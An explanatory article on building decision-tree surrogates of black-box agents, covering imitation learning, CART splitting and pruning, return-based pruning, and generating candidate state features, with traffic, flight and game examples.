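# Decision-tree models of black-box agents: imitating a policy and recovering the state features behind it

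## What it means to model an agent from its behaviour

A decision-tree model of a black-box agent is a readable copy of a decision-making system whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. The system may be a neural network, a manufacturer's secret controller, or a human operator. Researchers record the situations the system faces and what it does in each, then fit a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that makes the same choices. The technique is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. Interest in it has grown with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to act by trial and error. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) names healthcare, autonomous driving and financial risk assessment as areas where such networks are unsuitable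 because they are opaque.

Software controls the accelerator and brake of a car approaching a junction where a second road joins its own. An observer wants to know what determines the car's acceleration but cannot see the code. The observer does have a record of the position and speed of every nearby vehicle at each moment, and of whether the car then sped up, slowed down or held its speed. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) uses a traffic simulator of roughly this kind, in which eleven vehicles share a track with junctions and each picks one of five acceleration levels at every time step. The researchers wrote the controllers by hand and then treated them as unreadable.

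### States, actions and trees

The task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the positions and speeds of all the vehicles and the location of the junctions. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as braking hard. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. A designer might give the car a small reward for every metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision. Many papers discount later rewards, making the return Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at time step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

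A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. Some policies always give the same action in the same state; others give each action a probability. The observer wants to learn the policy of the target agent, which is the agent under study. The simpler model that copies this policy is called the surrogate. Imitation learning means learning a policy from a record of another agent's behaviour rather than from rewards.

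A decision tree reaches its output through yes-or-no tests on features, quantities computed from the state. Suppose the tree for the car first tests whether the junction is within 30 metres. If it isn't, the tree predicts "speed up". If it is, the tree tests whether another vehicle is closer to the junction, and predicts "brake" if so and "hold speed" if not. This tree has three leaves, or end points, each covering one region of states and giving one prediction for it. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) describes the standard version, in which a leaf predicts the most common action among the recorded states that fall into it. Each test usually compares one feature with one threshold, so a leaf's region is a box with sides parallel to the feature axes.

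### Two functions behind one record

Few controllers need the whole state. A driver near a junction, for example, attends to the gap in front of her and not to the coordinates of every car in town. Bewley and colleagues therefore model the agent as acting in two steps. It first turns the state s into a list of features, the representation x = φ(s), and then chooses its action from x alone, a = π(x). The observer sees s and a, but not x, φ or π.

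A tree fitted to the raw state can need more leaves than one fitted to suitable features φ. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the other vehicle is nearer to the junction than the car is. The raw state contains the car's distance to the junction, d₁, and the other vehicle's, d₂, so the rule is d₂ < d₁. Its boundary is a diagonal line when one distance is plotted against the other. A tree that compares single numbers with thresholds can only approximate that diagonal with a staircase, and each step requires extra leaves. If φ includes the difference d₂ − d₁, the tree needs only one test.

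Choosing a few features by hand carries the opposite risk of leaving out information the agent uses. If the observer's guess at φ gives two states identical features, but the agent brakes in one and accelerates in the other, no tree on those features can predict both actions correctly, however much data it is trained on.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to the neural policies of simulated drones that exchange messages. They measured agreement, the share of tested states in which the surrogate and the target agent choose the same action (many papers call it fidelity). Trees using the drones' raw observations, 14 numbers for position, velocity and local sensing, reached 78.2% agreement. With 50 features designed for the task, agreement rose to 97.9%. Some of that gain probably comes from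 added information, not only from putting the same information in a more convenient form, because the designed features include messages from neighbouring drones, which the raw observations seem to leave out.

So the observer has to guess both functions. Given N recorded pairs of state and action, Bewley and colleagues look for a φ′ and a π′ that minimise

Σₜ ℓ(π′(φ′(sₜ)), aₜ), summed over t = 1 to N,

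where ℓ is a penalty for predicting one action when the agent took another, and where both functions must come from families that a person can understand. Without that last condition the problem has useless solutions: φ′ could be a second neural network that does all the work, with a trivial tree on top. Their own approach, in outline, is to generate a large set of candidate features, quantities computed from the state that the tree may use in its tests, and to let the tree pick among them.

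From behaviour alone, the features that the tree keeps can only be a guess at the agent's representation. The agent uses one function to turn states into features and another to turn features into actions, and the record constrains only their combination. For example, a controller that computes the difference between two distances, d₂ − d₁, and tests its sign brakes in exactly the same states as a controller that holds both distances and compares them.

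### Explaining, replacing and checking

People want such trees for different reasons. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) lists formal verification, detecting misaligned behaviour and analysing which features matter. It helps to ask whether the tree or the original agent will be in control after the analysis.

When the goal is to explain a controller, the original controller keeps running the system and the tree only describes its behaviour. The description is only as good as its agreement with the controller. If the controller brakes dangerously late and the tree brakes on time, the tree is a bad explanation, even though it would be a better controller.

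If the tree is meant to replace the agent, its return matters most, and a disagreement with the agent may be an improvement. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) does something similar with short programs instead of trees, searching for programs that imitate a neural network driving a simulated racing car. The programs performed less well than the networks, but they drove more smoothly and transferred better to new tracks. One can also train a readable replacement from scratch, without a target agent, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as a separate approach from fitting a surrogate.

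Checking means establishing before deployment that an agent has some property, such as never entering an occupied junction. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees largely for this purpose, because existing software can prove things about a tree that are very hard to prove about a neural network. They tried to prove that a tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong. The software found a case in which it lost, and they showed that a slightly longer paddle removed the fault.

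A proof of this sort applies to the tree, which is enough if the tree then drives the car. If the network goes on driving, the proof doesn't establish what happens wherever the two disagree. Farooq and Iqbal have to address this gap because they aim to certify the drones' original networks. They checked 18 properties of the trees, of which 16 held, and estimated the probability of a collision at 0.3% against a limit of 1%. They then simulated the networks and found that their safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. That statistical comparison is decent evidence for those drones on that 20-by-20 grid, but any formal guarantee applies only to the trees, and even there it depends on an estimated model of how neighbouring drones behave.

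The purpose also affects how large a tree can be. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 leaves per drone at a depth of 15 tests. A verification program can handle trees of that size, but no person will read through them. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) aims for trees that people can read, so it measures interpretability by the number of leaves and prunes trees to reduce that number.

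One study often pursues several aims. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fit trees and two kinds of linear model to networks that play Atari games. They score these models on agreement with the network, which matters for explaining it, and on return, which matters for replacing it. They also show volunteers clips of play by the network and by the readable policy and ask how much they trust each. A high trust score for the tree's play would be a reason to use the tree, but not a reason to trust the network.

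### Watching and asking

Observers differ in what they can do with the target agent. Bewley and colleagues assume a passive observer, who sees the state and action at each time step but cannot intervene. A roadside camera at the junction is in this position, and it records little beyond the states that traffic happens to produce. If two cars seldom reach the junction together, the record contains few examples of how the controller handles that case, so the tree's prediction there is mostly extrapolation.

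Query access is the ability to find out what the target agent would do in any chosen state. An engineer who can run the controller on a bench has query access even if she doesn't understand the code, because she can feed in a made-up traffic situation and record the response. Craven and Shavlik explain in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that a tree divides up its data as it grows, so the tests near the bottom are based on few examples. With query access to a network, the algorithm can generate as many new examples as each test needs and label them with the network's responses. Their algorithm considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

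Made-up examples can describe impossible situations. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm drew each feature's value separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits that earlier tests in the branch had set. At the junction, this procedure could put two cars in the same spot, and the engineer would learn nothing about traffic from the controller's response.

Some studies with query access use only part of it. Qian and colleagues could query their networks in any state, but trained their surrogates only on states that the networks visited in 1,000 episodes per game. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, also queries the network for its action in states that the tree reaches when the tree is in control. Such queries are largely unavailable when the target is human, because nobody can place a pilot in 100,000 arbitrary positions and wait for a response.

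### From flight logs to neural networks

Some early work modelled human pilots. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log a pilot's actions, then turned the logs into decision trees that served as an autopilot. Bain and Sammut (2001) give the details in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Three people flew the same flight plan 30 times each, producing about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because the pilots had different styles. They divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees for each stage, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps.

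Some of these trees are very small. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off has three leaves. Its rule is to keep the pitch level if the nose is already above an elevation of 4 or if the aircraft is standing still, and otherwise to pull up hard.

The pilots only loosely matched the model of an agent that responds to the current state. People take at least a second to react to a sudden event, and a good pilot often prepares a response before the event arrives. The simulator therefore paired each action with the state from some time earlier, and the autopilot applied its commands with a matching delay. The length of the delay was an estimate, because nobody could tell from the log what had prompted an action.

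The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut attribute this to pruning, the removal of branches that contribute little, which seemed to remove the pilots' slips and corrections. This is useful in an autopilot, but it leaves out behaviour that an explanation of the pilots should cover. They also report that the rules were often large and hard to understand, and that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data.

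In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik applied trees to neural networks with an algorithm called TREPAN. The networks were classifiers rather than controllers, trained on congressional voting records, heart-disease patients and two kinds of DNA sequence. Each tree had at most 15 tests, some of them compound, and the trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the data in all four domains, although in one the difference was not statistically significant. For heart disease, TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a standard tree-growing program and 84.5% for the network itself. Bastani and colleagues draw on later work for an explanation, which is that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent solutions that simpler models cannot. If so, a tree may do better learning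 from a network's answers than from the original data.

From about 2018, deep reinforcement learning gave researchers new agents to model. Bastani and colleagues distilled neural networks into trees by training the trees on the networks' outputs, and obtained trees of under 1,000 nodes that played Atari Pong perfectly from a symbolic description of the game. Verma and colleagues' racing programs had access to 29 sensors, and the program for acceleration used two of them, the car's position on the track and its engine speed. In both studies, the inputs were quantities that already had names. Two years later, Bewley and colleagues made choosing the quantities part of the problem, and that problem is still open. Qian and colleagues' trees for Atari games test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and a reader still has to work out what each number stands for.

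## Growing and pruning a tree that copies an agent's actions

Many surrogate trees come from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and three colleagues described in a 1984 book. Bewley and colleagues use a slightly modified version on their traffic controllers.

### Choosing one test at a time

CART starts from a table with one row for each recorded state. The last column holds the action the agent took, and the other columns hold the candidate features. Here is a made-up table for the car approaching the junction, with actions on a scale from −2 (brake hard) to +2 (accelerate hard).

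| Distance to junction (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | −2 |
| 15 | 12 | −2 |
| 20 | 8 | −2 |
| 25 | 14 | −2 |
| 40 | 7 | +1 |
| 50 | 13 | 0 |
| 60 | 9 | +1 |
| 70 | 15 | 0 |

The algorithm searches for the single test that best separates rows with different actions. It sorts the rows by each feature in turn and tries a threshold between every pair of neighbouring values. With two features and eight distinct values in each column, there are seven thresholds per feature, or fourteen possible tests.

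To compare the tests, CART measures how mixed the actions in a group of rows are. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σₐ P(a)², where P(a) is the share of rows with action a. It is zero when every row has the same action. In the full table, half the rows have action −2, a quarter have 0 and a quarter have +1, so the impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.625.

A test divides the N rows at a node n into a left group L and a right group R, with N_L and N_R rows. Its score is the drop in impurity,

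ΔI = I(n) − (N_L/N) I(L) − (N_R/N) I(R).

The test "distance ≤ 32.5" puts the four braking rows on the left, where the impurity is 0, and the other four on the right, where it is 0.5. The weighted average impurity is 0.25, a drop of 0.375. The best test on speed, at 12.5 m/s, lowers impurity by only about 0.16, so CART splits on distance.

It then repeats the search on each group. The left group needs no further test. In the right group, "speed ≤ 11" separates the +1 rows from the 0 rows perfectly. The finished tree has three leaves: brake hard if near the junction, accelerate if far from it and slow, and hold speed if far from it and fast.

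Real records seldom separate this neatly, so most users stop the recursion early. *Decision Trees*, the documentation for scikit-learn's widely used free implementation, describes setting a maximum depth or a minimum number of rows per node. If the limit is on the number of leaves instead, the order of splitting matters. CART finishes one branch before starting the next, so it can use up all the leaves in one region of the state space. Bewley and Lawry always split the leaf with the largest product of impurity and row count, so new tests go where the most unexplained behaviour remains.

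Growing a tree by minimising impurity helps it predict actions correctly, because counting errors can overlook useful tests. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) gives an example. Suppose the controller holds its speed in 80% of a node's rows, and a test splits them into one group where it always does so and another where it does so 54% of the time. Both groups still predict "hold speed", so the number of errors doesn't change. But the test has isolated the uncertainty in one group, where a second test may resolve it, and Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to about 0.22.

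### Making large mistakes count for more

Gini impurity treats all wrong predictions alike. That suits a car badly, because predicting +1 when the controller held its speed is a small error, while predicting +2 when it braked hard could mean a crash. Bewley and colleagues build the penalty ℓ into the impurity itself:

I(n) = Σₐ Σₐ′ P(a) P(a′) ℓ(a, a′).

I(n) is the average penalty when we draw two rows at random from the node, with replacement, and use the second row's action as a prediction of the first's.

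Gini impurity is the special case in which ℓ is 0 for equal actions and 1 for different ones. For a given action a, the inner sum is then the total share of the other actions, 1 − P(a). The whole expression becomes Σₐ P(a)(1 − P(a)), which equals 1 − Σₐ P(a)² because the shares sum to 1.

Suppose one node contains equal numbers of the actions 0 and +1, and another contains equal numbers of −2 and +2. Both have a Gini impurity of 0.5. The traffic study uses the penalty ℓ(a, a′) = |a − a′|. Two actions drawn at random from either node differ with probability 0.5, but the penalty for a difference is 1 in the first node and 4 in the second. The first node therefore scores 0.5 and the second 2.0, so CART gains four times as much from separating the actions in the second.

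For the whole tree in the table above, the test that separates 0 from +1 accounts for 40% of the total drop in Gini impurity. Under ℓ = |a − a′|, the starting impurity is 1.375, and the same test removes only 0.25, or 18%. The distance test, which separates braking from the other actions, removes the rest.

With ℓ = (a − a′)², the formula gives twice the variance, and CART uses variance for continuous actions.

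The formula is older than this application. Therneau and Atkinson call it the generalized Gini index, note that the original CART software offered it, and raise two objections. The first is that for some penalties the measure isn't concave, and concavity is what guarantees that a split never raises the average impurity. The traffic study's penalty, |a − a′|, does give a concave measure. On a five-level scale, its impurity is the sum of four ordinary Gini impurities, one for each way of cutting the scale into lower and higher levels, and each of those is concave.

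Their second objection, which matters more for safety, is that the double sum counts every pair of actions in both orders, so it averages ℓ(a, a′) with ℓ(a′, a). Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 10 for predicting "accelerate" when the controller braked and 1 for the opposite mistake. The formula gives both mistakes a penalty of 5.5. With only two possible actions, the penalties just multiply the Gini impurity by a constant, so CART chooses the same tests as it would without them. Therneau and Atkinson's software instead reweights the rows so that actions with higher penalties for being mispredicted count as if they were more common.

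The penalty also affects which action a leaf should predict. Suppose 40% of the rows in a leaf have −2, 30% have +1 and 30% have +2. Under |a − a′|, predicting the most common action, −2, gives an average penalty of 2.1, while predicting the median, +1, gives 1.5. For continuous actions, trees usually predict the mean, which can be an action that the agent never takes. For example, a leaf split evenly between hard braking and hard acceleration would predict holding speed.

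### Cutting the tree back

Bewley and colleagues let their trees grow until every leaf is pure. Such a tree reproduces the training table almost by rote, accidents included, so they cut it back with minimal cost-complexity pruning, another method from the 1984 book. It scores a tree T by

R_α(T) = R(T) + α|T|,

where R(T) is the error rate on the training data, |T| is the number of leaves, and α ≥ 0 is the price of a leaf. scikit-learn replaces the error rate with the weighted impurity of the leaves, but the procedure is the same.

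Suppose a tree fitted to 1,000 recorded states has five leaves and mispredicts the agent's action in 20 of those states. The tree first tests whether the junction is within 30 metres. If it is, the tree tests whether another vehicle is closer to the junction. If the junction is farther away, the tree tests the car's speed and then, on one branch, the gap to the vehicle ahead.

The algorithm calculates for each test t how much error the tree would take on per leaf saved if t and everything below it became a single leaf:

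α(t) = (R(t) − R(Tₜ)) / (|Tₜ| − 1).

Here Tₜ is the branch that starts at t, and R(t) is the error of the leaf that would replace it. Suppose removing the gap test adds 4 errors and eliminates one leaf, so the error rises by 0.004 per leaf. Removing the speed test also removes the gap test, which adds 30 errors and eliminates two leaves, or 0.015 per leaf. Removing the test on the other vehicle adds 60 errors and eliminates one leaf, or 0.060 per leaf. The gap test has the smallest increase, making it the weakest link, so the algorithm removes it first and then recalculates. The speed test now has only two leaves below it, and removing it would add 26 errors, so its increase per leaf is now 0.026. Repeating this until one leaf remains gives a sequence of trees.

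| Leaves | Last test removed | Errors in 1,000 | Lowest total score when α is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | gap to vehicle ahead | 24 | 0.004 |
| 3 | speed | 50 | 0.026 |
| 2 | other vehicle closer | 110 | 0.060 |
| 1 | distance to junction | 400 | 0.290 |

Each tree has the lowest score until α reaches the value in the next row. At α = 0.01, for example, the four-leaf tree scores 0.024 + 0.04 = 0.064, compared with 0.070 for five leaves and 0.080 for three.

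Each tree in the sequence is a pruned version of the one before it, so a feature that drops out never reappears. This is useful for recovering an agent's representation. In the example, the estimated representation loses the gap first, then the speed, then the comparison with the other vehicle.

Therneau and Atkinson illustrate how well pruning can discard useless features. They simulate a faulty digital display whose seven lights each show the wrong state 10% of the time, add 17 lights that flicker at random, and grow a tree on 200 examples to identify the digit. The pruned tree tests six of the seven real lights and none of the random ones. This case is easy because the random lights are unrelated to the digit. Features computed from the same traffic scene are often correlated, so a tree can test an irrelevant feature in place of a relevant one.

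The standard way to choose α is cross-validation, which divides the data into perhaps ten parts, grows and prunes a tree on nine of them, and measures its errors on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Error often falls steeply as the tree grows and then levels off, and chance largely determines which tree on the flat stretch has the lowest error. Therneau and Atkinson therefore describe a rule that selects the simplest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the minimum. Bewley and colleagues examined several trees along the sequence instead of choosing one, and moderate pruning reduced accuracy only slightly on the traffic task.

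### What a greedy search misses

CART greedily chooses the test with the largest immediate gain and never revises that choice. For some rules, no single test has any gain at first. For example, a controller on a two-lane road might slow the car down exactly when another vehicle is in the same lane, with all four combinations of lanes equally common. The car then slows down half the time whichever lane it is in, and half the time whichever lane the other vehicle is in. Testing either lane alone doesn't lower the impurity, although a tree that tests both predicts every action with four leaves.

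If the table also contains the time of day, and the controller happened to slow down slightly more often in the morning, CART will test the time of day first. It must then learn the lane rule separately for mornings and afternoons, which takes up to eight leaves. Someone reading the tree from the top would conclude that the time of day matters most to the controller. Pruning can't fix this, because it removes branches from the bottom and the irrelevant test is at the root. Adding a candidate feature for "same lane" would fix it, because the tree would then need only one test on that feature.

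The early choices also make trees unstable. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. When two features score almost equally at the root, a few extra rows can change which one is chosen, and every later test depends on that choice.

Instead of growing a tree greedily, one split at a time, a program can search for the best whole tree of a given size. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Greedy trees can in theory be larger than the best tree by any factor. Programs that find optimal trees have improved, and one can now handle hundreds of thousands of rows. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare the two approaches on 109 real datasets. On average, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate.

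When both kinds of tree had the same depth limit, greedy trees failed to recover the optimal tree no matter how much data was used. Without a depth limit, greedy trees matched or exceeded the optimal tree's accuracy but were always larger. An engineer who can query a black-box agent can label as many states as she likes. More labels will make a large greedy tree more faithful to the agent, but they won't by themselves make it small enough to read. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) also describes the weakness of greedy methods as most consequential in shallow trees, which are the ones people can follow.

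The comparison is limited evidence about agents because Van der Linden and colleagues studied predictions with two possible classes, whereas the traffic controllers choose among five acceleration levels. The tree that best fits a fixed table also may not drive best. Greedy trees look better on some measures of size, too. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Murthy and Salzberg, who generated data from known trees and found that the average path through the greedy tree was close to the optimal length, although the longest path was about twice as long as it should have been. That longest path may not matter to someone who only wants to trace typical decisions.

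### Richer tests and richer leaves

An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features, so it can express a rule such as d₂ < d₁ in one split instead of approximating it with a series of single-feature splits. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) uses a restricted version. Its method, INTERPRETER, adds a column to the table for the difference between each pair of features and then runs ordinary CART on the wider table.

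In the game-by-game comparison on Atari, no tree with single-feature tests came close to the neural network's score, even with many nodes. When the tests could also use differences between features, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of eight games. These trees still failed at Tennis and at two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

The wider table needs much more memory. Seaquest, a submarine game, has a state of 172 numbers and so 14,706 possible pairs. On games like this, Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory until they removed features that never change during play, which reduced Seaquest to 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs.

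They argue that differences between features stay readable because they usually represent distances, such as how far the player is from the ball. That is plausible for Pong, but less so for another of their examples, a tree that copies a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree chooses the same amounts with 100% accuracy, but its first test is whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. Subtracting days from a quantity of nitrogen has no obvious meaning, and a reader would struggle to recover the expert's schedule from it. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy as easier to interpret than policies from three other methods, but none of those policies was a tree with single-feature tests, so the ratings don't show how much harder the differences make a tree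 to interpret.

Predicting a constant action at each leaf causes problems when the agent's actions are continuous. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fits a tree to a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuous force. The tree can produce only as many levels of force as it has leaves. On the same recorded states, its forces rise and fall with the network's, but when the tree controls the cart, it switches rapidly between pushing in opposite directions, while the network pushes smoothly.

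Putting a linear formula at each leaf removes the steps. The leaf then predicts a = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines such leaves with oblique tests that can involve any number of features. Its algorithm scores a test by fitting a linear regression to the data on each side and measuring the remaining squared error. It tries many random dividing planes, refines the best one with an evolutionary search, and removes features that contribute little from the leaf formulas. On nine control tasks, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report trees that imitate the network more closely than existing methods do, with fewer parameters. Fewer parameters don't always make a tree easier to read, though, because one test that weighs ten quantities may replace twenty simple tests but is hard to check at a glance.

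Linear pieces are easier to read for some tasks than for others. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the state space by nearest neighbour rather than with a tree, but they also attach a linear formula to each region. For a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, one of their formulas sets the force to −1.8 times position plus 39.9 times velocity minus 1.6. The large weight on velocity means that the engine mostly pushes the way the car is already moving, which is how the car gets out of the valley. About six formulas earned a return of 90.8 on this task, compared with the network's 93.7. A two-legged robot needed about 117 formulas, each over 24 state variables, and they earned 226, compared with the network's 313. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's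 regions make it harder to infer the reasons for its behaviour.

Soft trees differ most from the original, readable decision tree. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the features and converts it into a probability of going right, σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A state therefore reaches every leaf to some degree, and the tree outputs the average of the leaves' action probabilities, weighted by how strongly the state reaches each leaf. Because small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output, gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can adjust all the nodes together, whereas CART can't revise its early splits. Coppens and colleagues used a soft tree in 2019 to copy an agent in a tile-based game. No single path explains such a tree's choice of action, so anyone trying to understand it would have to consider all the paths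 at once.

### Pruning by return

Cost-complexity pruning counts wrong predictions. When the tree will replace the agent, one can instead run the tree after each cut and measure how the return changes. Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic do this in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a 2026 manuscript under revision. They distilled neural networks for ten standard control tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of shrinking them, including limiting the depth and turning a node into a leaf once its impurity is low enough. After each step they also merged neighbouring leaves that predict the same action, which simplifies the tree without changing its behaviour.

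Ringer and Tokic's third method counts how often each node is visited while the tree runs, then tries removing the least visited nodes in batches. It keeps a cut only if the return stays above a threshold, which depends on the original tree's return and the return after the previous cut. The paper's text and pseudocode define this threshold differently. If removing a batch lowers the return too far, the method halves the batch and tries again, to find the nodes that matter. Ringer and Tokic conclude that this method did best on most tasks.

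Some rarely visited nodes are still needed. A tree for the car at the junction might use its emergency-braking branch once in a thousand runs. Checking the pruned tree's return protects that branch only if the test runs include an emergency.

Before pruning, most trees scored close to the networks they copied. In CartPole, another pole-balancing task, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. The gap was much larger for the more demanding simulated robots. The tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah, and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves is the cause. The constant predictions at those leaves may also contribute, given the chattering in the cart experiment.

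They list selected steps from pruning a tree that lands a simulated spacecraft with continuous engine control, where the network earned about 262.

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

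The return falls unevenly as the tree shrinks. The 32-leaf tree did better than the 121-leaf tree, but removing one more leaf lowered its return by 38 points. With spreads this wide, some of these changes may be chance. A patient reader could follow a tree with 32 leaves but not one with 1,024, so losing about 30 points by using the smaller tree could be worthwhile for someone who wants a readable replacement. On CartPole, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

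The results are harder to use for explaining the network, because Ringer and Tokic report the tree's return and size but not how often it agrees with the network. In the version of the landing task with discrete engine commands, the tree earned a return of 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. A tree that lands so much better than the network must choose different actions in some states that affect the return. Pruning by return can widen that difference, because it accepts any cut that keeps the return up, even if the tree then acts less like the network.

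## Generating candidate state features and selecting among them

CART can test only the columns in its table, so someone has to choose them. The table for the car near the junction had distance and speed. If the controller responds to which vehicle will reach the junction first, a tree grown from that table can't show it. In a short workshop paper in September 2020, Bewley and colleagues presented interpretable imitation learning, or I2L, a method intended to work without the observer naming the right features in advance. The observer supplies a few elementary operations on the state, such as finding the next junction in front of a vehicle. A program combines these operations into a large set of candidate features, and CART chooses among them.

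### Building features from elementary operations

The traffic study uses eight operations. Each accepts certain kinds of input and returns one kind of output.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| pos | a vehicle or junction | its position |
| speed | a vehicle | its speed |
| fj | a vehicle | the next junction in front of it |
| fa | a vehicle or junction | the next vehicle in front of it |
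| ba | a vehicle or junction | the next vehicle behind it |
| twin | a junction | the same junction as the other road reaches it |
| sep | two positions | the separation between them |
| sub | two speeds or two separations | the difference between them |

A junction has two positions because two stretches of the track meet there, and twin switches from one to the other.

Suppose a car, i, is 100 metres along the track. The program can build the gap between the next junction and the vehicle approaching it on the other road in five steps:

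1. fj finds the junction in front of the car, at 130 metres.
2. twin switches to the other road's side of that junction, at 410 metres.
3. ba finds the next vehicle behind that point.
4. pos returns the vehicle's position, 390 metres, and the junction's, 410 metres.
5. sep returns the separation, 20 metres.

Written as one expression, the feature is

sep(pos(ba(twin(fj(i)))), pos(twin(fj(i)))).

The car's own distance to the junction is sep(pos(i), pos(fj(i))), or 30 metres. Applying sub to the two separations gives the difference used in the braking rule, d₂ − d₁ = 20 − 30 = −10, so the other vehicle is 10 metres closer.

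The observer also limits how deeply operations can nest. This limit, r, is 6 in the traffic study. If each nested operation counts as one level, the difference d₂ − d₁ reaches this limit, because it requires fj, twin, ba, pos, sep and sub in turn. With r = 5, the table would contain both distances but not their difference.

The input rules keep the features meaningful. The sub operation accepts only two speeds or two separations, so the program never subtracts a speed from a distance. INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, has no such rule, which allowed nitrogen minus days to appear as a feature in its fertiliser tree.

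The operations that find vehicles and junctions matter even more. Raw traffic data might have one column for the position of vehicle 7 and another for vehicle 8. Vehicle 7 matters to the car only while it's nearby, and a minute later vehicle 8 may have taken its place. A tree using the raw columns would have to identify the nearest vehicle before using its position. With ba and fa, one column always describes whichever vehicle is in the relevant place. Pairwise differences are enough in a game like Pong, where the same column always holds the ball's height. Kohler and colleagues' trees can also subtract an object's previous position from its current one to measure its movement.

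The number of expressions that refer to an object triples with each level of depth, because the program can move from a vehicle to another object with fj, fa or ba, and from a junction with fa, ba or twin. Within four levels, 81 expressions refer to vehicles, counting the car itself. Comparing the speeds of every pair would give 3,240 features at depth 6, not counting comparisons of distance. Many would be duplicates. For example, the vehicle behind the vehicle in front of the car is the car itself. Bewley and colleagues ended up with 308 features, which they describe as all the valid ones, but they don't explain what makes a feature valid.

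Researchers in automated planning have an explicit rule for removing duplicate features. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) looks for policies that solve every puzzle of a given kind, such as uncovering a particular block, A, in any arrangement of stacked blocks. Its program builds features from basic facts, such as which block is on which. Two features are enough to solve this puzzle: the number of blocks above A and whether the gripper is holding a block. If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A, the policy picks one up. If the gripper is holding a block, the policy puts it down somewhere not above A.

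Bonet and Geffner's program discards a feature if a simpler one has the same value in every recorded state. The same rule would shrink the traffic table, but which features it discarded would depend on the recording. If traffic was light and no vehicle ever came between the car and the next junction, "the next vehicle in front of the car" and "the next vehicle in front of the junction" would always be the same vehicle, and the program would discard one of the two features. In heavier traffic the features would differ, and the controller might use the discarded one.

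Their program can also merge two features that are zero in the same states and always rise and fall together, even if their values differ. This works for their rules, which check only whether a count is zero and which way it changes. It would be risky for a tree that tests whether the junction is within 30 metres, because that test depends on the exact value.

### Choosing features by growing a tree

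The rest of the I2L procedure uses the tree-growing methods already described. For each recorded state, a program computes all the candidate features and stores them with the agent's action as one row of a table. CART grows a tree on this table, cost-complexity pruning produces a sequence of smaller trees, and the observer chooses one. The estimated representation, φ′, consists of every feature the chosen tree tests. If the tree tests only the car's speed, its distance to the junction and the difference d₂ − d₁, then φ′ contains those three features and leaves out the other 305.

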